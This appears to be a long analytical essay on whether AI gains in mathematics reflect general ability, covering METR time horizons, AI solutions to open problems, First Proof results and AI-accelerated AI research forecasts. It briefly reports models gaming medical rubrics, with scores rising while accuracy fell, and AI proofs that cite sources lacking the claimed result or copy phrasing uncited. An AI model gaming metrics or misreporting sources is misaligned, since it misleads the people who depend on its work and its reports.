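In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately on each of four subjects, using 5,000 problems per subject. The rows show the training subject, and the columns show the gain in percentage points on each test.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
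| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

Training on mathematics helped with other subjects much less than training on almost any other subject helped with mathematics. Of the four subjects, mathematics was the least useful training for science. It raised the model's science score from 11% to 20%, but this may not reflect new scientific ability. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. The model was probably just giving a usable answer more often.

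The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Adding mathematics training after the science training reduced the score to 25.4%, while adding it before raised the score to 40.8%.

Other experiments found that training on other tasks improved results in mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its AIME score from 33.1% to 46.2%. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and no mathematics. The share of very hard contest problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

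Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the original model's pretraining already included a great deal of mathematics, so training in any kind of careful reasoning brought that knowledge out. They think pretraining contained less science, and few logic problems and puzzles. If they are right, mathematics training should help most in fields that books and websites cover well, and least in work that people rarely write down.

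This gives some support to the general-ability reading, since part of what models learn from mathematics is useful elsewhere. But the gains are uneven and usually smaller than those from training on the other task directly. The main limitation is that these models are small, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and were trained briefly on one or two subjects, while the leading companies train far larger models on many subjects at once. Transfer could be stronger in those larger models, and mixing subjects may prevent much of the harm. Only the companies could run the same experiment on their best models.

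### How fast other fields are improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. With the average slope it found on software tasks, the curve is roughly

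chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × log₂(task length / horizon))).

A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would thus succeed at about 35% of 200-minute tasks and 77% of 25-minute ones.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on existing benchmarks in several fields. For mathematics contests, science questions and software, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. On one set of contest problems, they doubled about every three months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

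If two fields improve at the same rate, the one that started behind stays behind by a constant amount of time. When horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years. METR likewise estimated that computer use is about two years behind. Driving is improving more slowly than mathematics, so it falls further behind every year.

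This counts against the idea that only mathematics and programming are improving, but it doesn't show that mathematics caused the progress elsewhere, because the companies were also working on the other fields. METR also notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, mostly need skills that these benchmarks don't test, so we have the least evidence about the fields where the two interpretations disagree most.

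Doublings of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If other fields are similar, a field whose horizon is passing through the easy stretch will seem to be catching up faster than it is.

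The horizon lengths are also less certain than their growth rates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about human completion times changed METR's doubling times by less than 10%, but could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error of that size wouldn't explain a 40- to 100-fold gap between fields.

### Where strong models were still weak in late 2026

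METR's latest update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A year and a half earlier, the horizon for software tasks had been around 100 minutes.

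Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two weaknesses that the same update found. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't easily check either kind of work.

A similar gap appeared between benchmarks and everyday work inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the companies' own data on research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

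METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some reasons to expect that benchmark performance may not carry over fully to other work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and easy to score, unlike most jobs. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

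These results fit the special-case reading better than a strong version of the general-ability reading, in which skill at judging arguments or designing tests should have risen along with skill at proofs. But the results come from one point in time, so they don't show how fast the models are improving at such work. A count of useful designs can also hide progress, because it stays at zero until a model produces its first useful one. If METR repeats the tests, the scores for philosophical arguments should be more informative, since they can show whether models are getting closer to human performance.

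## Whether contest-level skill led to new mathematics

Research mathematics directly tests what the 2025 medals meant, because sceptics made predictions about it. Gary Marcus and Daniel Litt both expected a wide gap between contest problems and research. Litt told Epoch AI that the gap was larger than some people thought, and that models had not yet solved problems that required creativity. When he asked models for ideas about a deep open problem, the answers were almost always nonsense. If this gap had lasted, models would have kept winning contests without solving well-known open problems.

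### From minor problems to famous ones

The first open problems that AI solved were easy. Many came from Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of questions that the mathematician Thomas Bloom now collects on a website. Litt thought the ones AI had solved by the time of his interview were about as hard as a low- or mid-tier IMO problem. Two AI systems, Aristotle and Aletheia, solved 13 of about 700 Erdős problems, according to He's count.

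Some people concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. In response, Bloom published a list of ten important ones on 16 April 2026. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but an OpenAI model solved one a month later, as he recounts in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

That was the first of a series of larger results, most of which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists:

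- May: OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
- July: Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when one polynomial map can undo another. It works in three or more dimensions, but not in two.
- August: OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. An internal Claude model showed that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that complex numbers can serve as consistent local coordinates on it.
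- September: OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem for a fluid under an outside force.
- October: OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.
- November: Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. With heavy use of AI, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also solved Navier–Stokes without an outside force.

Two more claims came in the first days of December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), describes a five-page paper in which Claude settled a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional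 spaces.

The results differ a good deal in how much people contributed and how well anyone has checked them:

| Result | Who posed the question | What AI did | What people did | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős, in 1946 | Found the whole proof in one attempt | Put the problem on a test list, improved the write-up, simplified the proof | Outside mathematicians, then Lean | Undisclosed |
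| Erdős problem 126 | Erdős | Wrote the whole proof in Lean | Picked the problem for a test | Lean | $154 to $249 per solution |
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | One of the Millennium problems | About 10,000 agents found a 166-page proof | Picked the problem; the origin of the method is in dispute | Lean | 130 billion tokens |
| October release | Mathematicians in many fields | Wrote 722 manuscripts | Picked about 4,000 problems to attempt | Lean for many; about half unverified at release | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
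| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, in 1859 | Did much of the work, especially near the end | Alpöge guided it for months | Lean | Undisclosed |

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the approach as well as the question.

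The October release is the hardest to judge. He reports that its contents range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. One of its stronger claims was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which the full proof superseded a month later.

### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

Among n points on a flat sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

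Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. Two grid points that are a steps apart horizontally and b steps apart vertically are √(a² + b²) apart. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point has 16 others at distance √65, counting all directions. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 points one unit away, which gives the grid about 8n unit-distance pairs, ignoring the edges.

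In larger grids, some distances occur in even more directions. The best choice gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this was true of every arrangement. The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, a tenfold increase in points gives each point about 3% more partners on average, however large the arrangement already is.

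The construction starts by writing each grid point as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Here 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are mirror images with the same length, so dividing the first by the second gives a number of length 1, (3 + 4i)/5. Every prime that factors this way gives new steps of length 1. Erdős's method needs more and more of these primes, but larger primes require a finer grid with more points, which offsets most of the gain from the extra steps.

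The model kept the set of primes fixed and changed the number system instead. In outline:

1. Take a larger number system, in which each number has f coordinates and each coordinate is a point in the plane.
2. Choose the system so that an ordinary prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors. Combining the factors gives about B^f steps, for some fixed B above 1. In the right kind of system, these steps have length 1 in every coordinate. (The model used several primes, and Sawin noticed that one is enough.)
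3. Collect the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of the centre. There are about A^f of them.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each. This leaves A^f points in the plane, with about B^f partners each.

The number of pairs is therefore roughly (A × B)^f, which is the number of points raised to the power 1 + log B/log A. With made-up values of A = 100 and B = 1.1, the exponent is about 1.02. The exponent doesn't depend on f, so it stays above 1 however large the system becomes.

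This works only if the numbers don't become too sparse as the systems grow. Golod and Shafarevich had already shown how to build an infinite sequence of suitable systems, and number theorists knew their work well.

Sawin explains that people had missed the construction because replacing the grid with any single, fixed number system gives exactly Erdős's old result, so nothing suggests that a more complicated system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems. He thought of letting them grow but found the idea "very scary", because so many choices have to fit together. Most experts believed the conjecture anyway, while the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to disprove it.

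The mathematicians disagreed about how original this was. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have ingenious ideas of their own. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

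Tim Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, then was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have required a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and suspects that a few short hints would have been enough for the counterexample. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

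The model combined known tools where specialists had not thought to use them. Much human research works the same way, so the result refutes the idea that models could only solve contest-style problems.

### Research problems under controlled conditions

AI companies choose which of their successes to announce, but First Proof gives every system the same ten questions. Mathematicians contribute the questions from their own research and have not published their solutions, so models can't look them up.

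| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time limit | One week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees |
| Best score out of 10 | About 6 | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| Cost of the best run | – | $3,200 | $1,888 |
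| OpenAI's model alone | About 5 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Cost of OpenAI's run | – | $117 | $36 |

The February batch was a trial, and nobody checked whether people had helped the models. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, but withdrew a sixth that it had at first believed was correct.

The June batch was much stricter, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The organisers ran publicly available models themselves, and two or three referees marked each solution without knowing which system had written it. The organisers had also tried the questions beforehand on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that some proofs were on the border between minor and major errors, so the scores in the table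 are ranges.

In October the best system was again ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It is a harness, software that calls a model many times and checks its work. According to First Proof (2026), it ran on GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven problems on its own. The model alone cost about $5 per correct answer, while ProofCouncil's two extra answers cost about $1,850 more. A difference of two problems between batches of ten could easily be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the fall in cost.

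The other systems did worse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports four correct answers for MerLean and three for Siege, a harness for Claude Opus 5.5. Siege declined to answer five questions. First Proof had introduced negative marks for wrong answers to encourage this.

Humanize, a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), solved nothing and cost about $2,000. Reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. Yet Kimi K3 had reached at least gold level in both independent tests on the 2026 Olympiad. In this case, Litt and Marcus were right that a model can do very well in contests and still be far from research level.

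In June, even the stronger systems often wrote proofs that covered routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Several solutions to one problem copied phrasing, terminology and labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who did this would have been accused of plagiarism. By October citations had improved, but they were adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average marks for writing.

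In June, one system solved a problem about random differential equations with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry.

First Proof's problems are still easier than research in one respect, because someone has already shown that a short proof exists. The organisers also consider finding conjectures and useful definitions at least as important as proving things, but they don't yet know how to test those skills.

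### Tests made of unsolved problems

Epoch AI has two tests whose answers nobody knows in advance. One of them, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, uses questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. By the autumn of 2026, AI alone had solved five of its 49 problems, and people working with AI had solved another five. The ten solved problems were 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" ones, 2 of the 18 "solid results", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs".

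One of the solved problems was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form a particular group, M23. Litt had been confident that people could do this if the US government spent a substantial part of its annual $200 million mathematics budget on it.

FrontierMath Erdős is harder. Bloom selected 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has 72 hours and $300 to write a complete proof in Lean, without internet access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first scores, in which GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none.

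The Lean requirement makes the test stricter than a search for new results. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long in prose, but one Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep older theorem from scratch. *Beyond the Library* (2026) needed only 14,831 lines because it assumed two older results. This burden is shrinking, though. Claude recently finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, which experts had expected to take most of a decade.

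Progress was faster outside the test's limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October, counting those from anyone, with or without AI. Many came from OpenAI's October release. So a quarter of these important and apparently difficult problems were solved in about two months.

### Litt's bet

In 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI on whether AI would be able to write top-level mathematics papers by itself by early 2030. The papers have to be good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2025 standards, and AI has to be able to produce them repeatedly at a marginal cost of around $100,000 each, the estimated cost of a human-written one.

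Litt bet against this at 3-to-1 odds, so he stood to lose three times as much as he could win. Such a bet breaks even if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding:

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

In the Epoch AI interview, Litt thought 25% was perhaps slightly low. He had also come to see the bet as a poor measure of whether AI would surpass human mathematicians, because some people already write *Annals* papers more often than he does, but he can still prove theorems that they can't.

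By February 2026 he expected to lose. That September, Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions". His premise was that they would soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics.

The unit distance result alone would not have settled the bet, because the bet's terms exclude a single lucky counterexample to a major conjecture. The results since August look much more like a repeatable ability. GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts at Erdős problems cost far less than the bet's limit, but the Navier–Stokes proof used 130 billion tokens and probably exceeded it. The main remaining doubt is whether the AI's own write-ups are good enough for the *Annals*, because First Proof's referees rated the writing poorly.

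### How selection affects the picture

Litt points out that the best autonomous results came from running models on whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solved. Terence Tao's comparison with a team leader who withdraws weak students applies here too. Wood warns that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof.

OpenAI's October release covers 372 of about 4,000 attempted problems, a success rate of about 9% if every result is correct. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts used as much on average, each success required the equivalent of about 32 hours.

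Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts at the 68 Erdős problems, often with larger budgets. The model solved five in total, and each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. But the model solved some of the problems consistently, including one in all six attempts and another in all four.

Models can now solve important open problems, but they are unlikely to solve any particular one that a mathematician picks. For forecasts, the success rate matters at least as much as the most famous success. A company can tolerate many failures when a computer checks the results, but not when an expert has to spend days checking each one.

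Tao told Patel in *Terence Tao* that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so the difficulty is now in checking them and finding out which ones matter. An idea's value can depend on what later researchers do with it, as with group theory, so he thinks developers may never be able to train models to recognise valuable ideas the way they train them on narrower problems.

### Who asks the questions

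People posed the original question behind every result in the table above, so these results don't contradict Ord's argument about the importance of questions. But the person using the AI sometimes contributed very little. Ord mentions an amateur with school-level mathematics who got a model to solve Erdős problem 1196, though most successful users have been professionals.

The best candidates for a valuable question that came from AI all relied heavily on people. Besides the pattern in elliptic curves, He considers two cases. In one, neural networks helped researchers at DeepMind find new relations between properties of knots, but the researchers proved the result themselves, so it didn't become an open question for others. In the other, AI helped discover unstable singularities in fluid equations, with a lot of guidance from experts.

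There is more evidence that AI creates new tools while answering other people's questions. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches OpenAI's October proofs for such tools. Its catalogue includes structures devised for the proofs, but also established methods applied in new settings and uncited rediscoveries of earlier ideas.

AI proofs also take different routes from human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that, in the results they cite, separate AI proofs are almost twice as similar to each other as to human proofs. This could make models good at finding what people overlook, as with the unit distance problem, but it could also mean that running more copies of a model adds less variety than hiring more mathematicians.

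In the Epoch AI interview, Litt said he would next look for an interesting new definition, a good question, a new phenomenon or the beginnings of a theory. In September 2026 he still saw weaknesses in these areas, but he advised mathematicians not to reorganise their profession around them, because models improve faster than universities adapt. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories and asking interesting questions.

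## Whether progress in mathematics predicts progress in AI research

Even if AI's skill in mathematics doesn't carry over to law, medicine or management, it could still point to a short timeline to AGI if AI research is as easy to train on as mathematics. A company could then train models that are very good at improving AI, and those models could work out how to make AI good at everything else. In that case, the special-case reading of the Olympiad medal would be correct but would no longer imply a long wait for AGI.

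When Patel published his forecast in November 2026, a reader who uses AI at work every day replied that things looked very different there. Patel conceded that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of the economy. But his forecast only depends on AI becoming excellent in one narrow field, AI research.

### Patel's argument

The argument in Patel's essay and his later replies to critics has four steps:

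1. AI research has measurable targets, so developers can train models to reach them.
2. Reaching these targets takes persistence and new combinations of known ideas more than new theory. Models are already very good at this kind of work in mathematics.
3. Better learning methods tend to work in many fields, as the transformer and reasoning models did.
4. AI that is very good at AI research could therefore fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and the result would be AI with general abilities.

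The most important target in step 1 is the prediction loss on text the model has not seen in training. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 5% probability would have a loss of about 3.0, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of about 2.3.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible, is an example of research on such a target. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Developers of much larger models have since adopted one of the methods, an optimiser called Muon. But AI agents had set only four of the records by April 2026, so a clear target had not yet been enough for AI to take over the work.

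Step 2 is Patel's answer to Ord. Mathematicians value a solved conjecture partly for the theory it may lead to, so settling thousands of conjectures one by one is of limited use to them. AI companies, by contrast, want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use a method without knowing why it works. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory over the past fifteen years.

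The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has an unfinished essay on how somebody could have invented the transformer, which was published in 2017, two years earlier. Many language models of the time read a text one word at a time and carried a summary forward. Researchers already knew of attention, a technique that lets a model look directly at other words in the text. Many had also seen that it could carry information across long passages and let more of the training run in parallel. The transformer kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading. This took no new theory, but somebody had to be willing to test whether attention would work without the word-by-word reading.

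The transformer's value was also easier to recognize than group theory's, which helps Patel's case. An ordinary benchmark showed it immediately, because the transformer beat the best existing translation systems, whereas the experts of Galois's time rejected his papers.

However, the example relies on hindsight. Attention was one of many known ideas in 2015, and most ways of combining them would have failed. Douglas may be right that there was a short path to the transformer, but an AI system without hindsight would have had to find it among the others, running the failed experiments along the way.

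### Who defines the targets

Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody has to define a metric before a model can improve on it. In her view, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. The experiments with medical rubrics illustrate this problem, because the trained model's scores rose while its answers became less accurate.

Patel replied that good measures of general progress already exist. Besides prediction loss, he suggested measuring how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it can solve, and how quickly it could work out general relativity if its training data ended in 1700.

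Prediction loss is a good answer to Wu for pretraining, since it is hard to fake on text that developers kept out of the model's training. The other measures are weaker. Once developers train models on many video games, a high score may show only skill at video games. The relativity test gives no useful signal until a model comes close to succeeding. The 2026 results show that a model can solve famous open problems and still be poor at other work.

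Some direct evidence also supports Wu's side. The models in METR's update failed to design useful new tests, and Kinniment and colleagues also report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. So in late 2026 people still had to do much of the work Wu describes. This is stronger evidence against full automation than against faster progress, because people can define the targets and leave the rest to AI.

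### Experiments need computing power

A model can write and check a proof in Lean at modest cost, but to test a new training method, a company has to train models with it, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. This training requires expensive chips, and some experiments take weeks regardless of the researcher's ability.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use AI, calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles disappear. It also reports that OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August for security reasons. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class training runs fell by 59%, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models, which suggests they had plenty of other experiments to run.

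Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model that lets us estimate how much this matters. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, then

pace of discovery = √(labour × computing power).

If labour and chips contribute equally to AI research, making every researcher ten times as productive with a fixed supply of chips would speed up the research only about 3.2 times (√10). The equal weighting is an assumption, but any model in which chips matter gives the same kind of result, whereas a search for proofs isn't limited as tightly by chips or anything else.

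### Data from other fields

Patel's third step could also fail if, for example, progress in medicine depends on data that only doctors can produce. He replies with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, using up to about $100,000 worth of computing. They compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data had contributed more than architecture to better pretraining. But the datasets had improved mainly because of better methods for filtering text and generating synthetic text, and Patel points out that machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields.

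This answers the objection for pretraining but doesn't settle it for reinforcement learning, where a judge has to know whether an answer is good. Even DeepSeek needed experts to score mathematical proofs before automatic checks could replace them. Medicine may need experts for longer, because a judge there has to know the facts.

### OpenAI's figures

AI companies now measure how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

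For a project of four such tasks in a row, where success on one doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing all four without help rose sixteenfold in seven months, from 0.3% to 4.5%, which is still too low for a company to leave the project to the agents.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Developers can usually test whether such code is fast and gives the right output, so the low success rate suggests that a task can have a fairly clear check and still be hard for AI.

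The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. The rate could rise because the agents improve or because researchers learn which tasks to give them. It could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length.

OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear.

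Other figures measure effort rather than results, so they don't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the median had risen to $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

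### Anthropic's figures

According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude was "leading" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This share doesn't directly measure how much faster the work went. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because people have to check Claude's work.

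Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers, informally estimating about a twelvefold increase in their own productivity, Cotra reports. METR (2026) had called an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Anthropic's official estimate was lower. Its public report in August described a speed-up from AI that was substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

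The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest earlier pace, if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

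### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from the eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

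METR based its published estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. It compared growth in the score since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
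| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a steady pace of progress with a single jump at the release of Mythos. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that pattern. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

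METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious obstacle to more of it over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasons for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that models are improving twice as fast at open-ended work. It may also partly reflect progress in mathematics, since Epoch AI's index uses FrontierMath.

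Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates what a doubling would mean for the researchers themselves:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through more efficient methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
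2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. By the square-root formula, a two- to threefold faster pace requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. The easiest improvements go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. This raises the estimate to roughly ten.

Cotra considers the result very uncertain but notes that it is close to the twelvefold increase that staff reported. The match is only mild support, given METR's earlier criticism of staff surveys. If the calculation is right, scarce computing power has reduced a tenfold gain in labour to a twofold gain in progress, but it has not prevented AI from speeding up AI research.

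### How much the forecasts rely on mathematics

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its timelines sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Later that month, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, discussed the same question with Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

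| Forecaster | Forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Progress in mathematics, plus the companies' and METR's figures |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027; 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |
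| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | AI research seems close to full automation |
| Erdil | About 20% chance of the same; median of 2040 for full automation | Too little evidence that AI progress can feed on itself for long |

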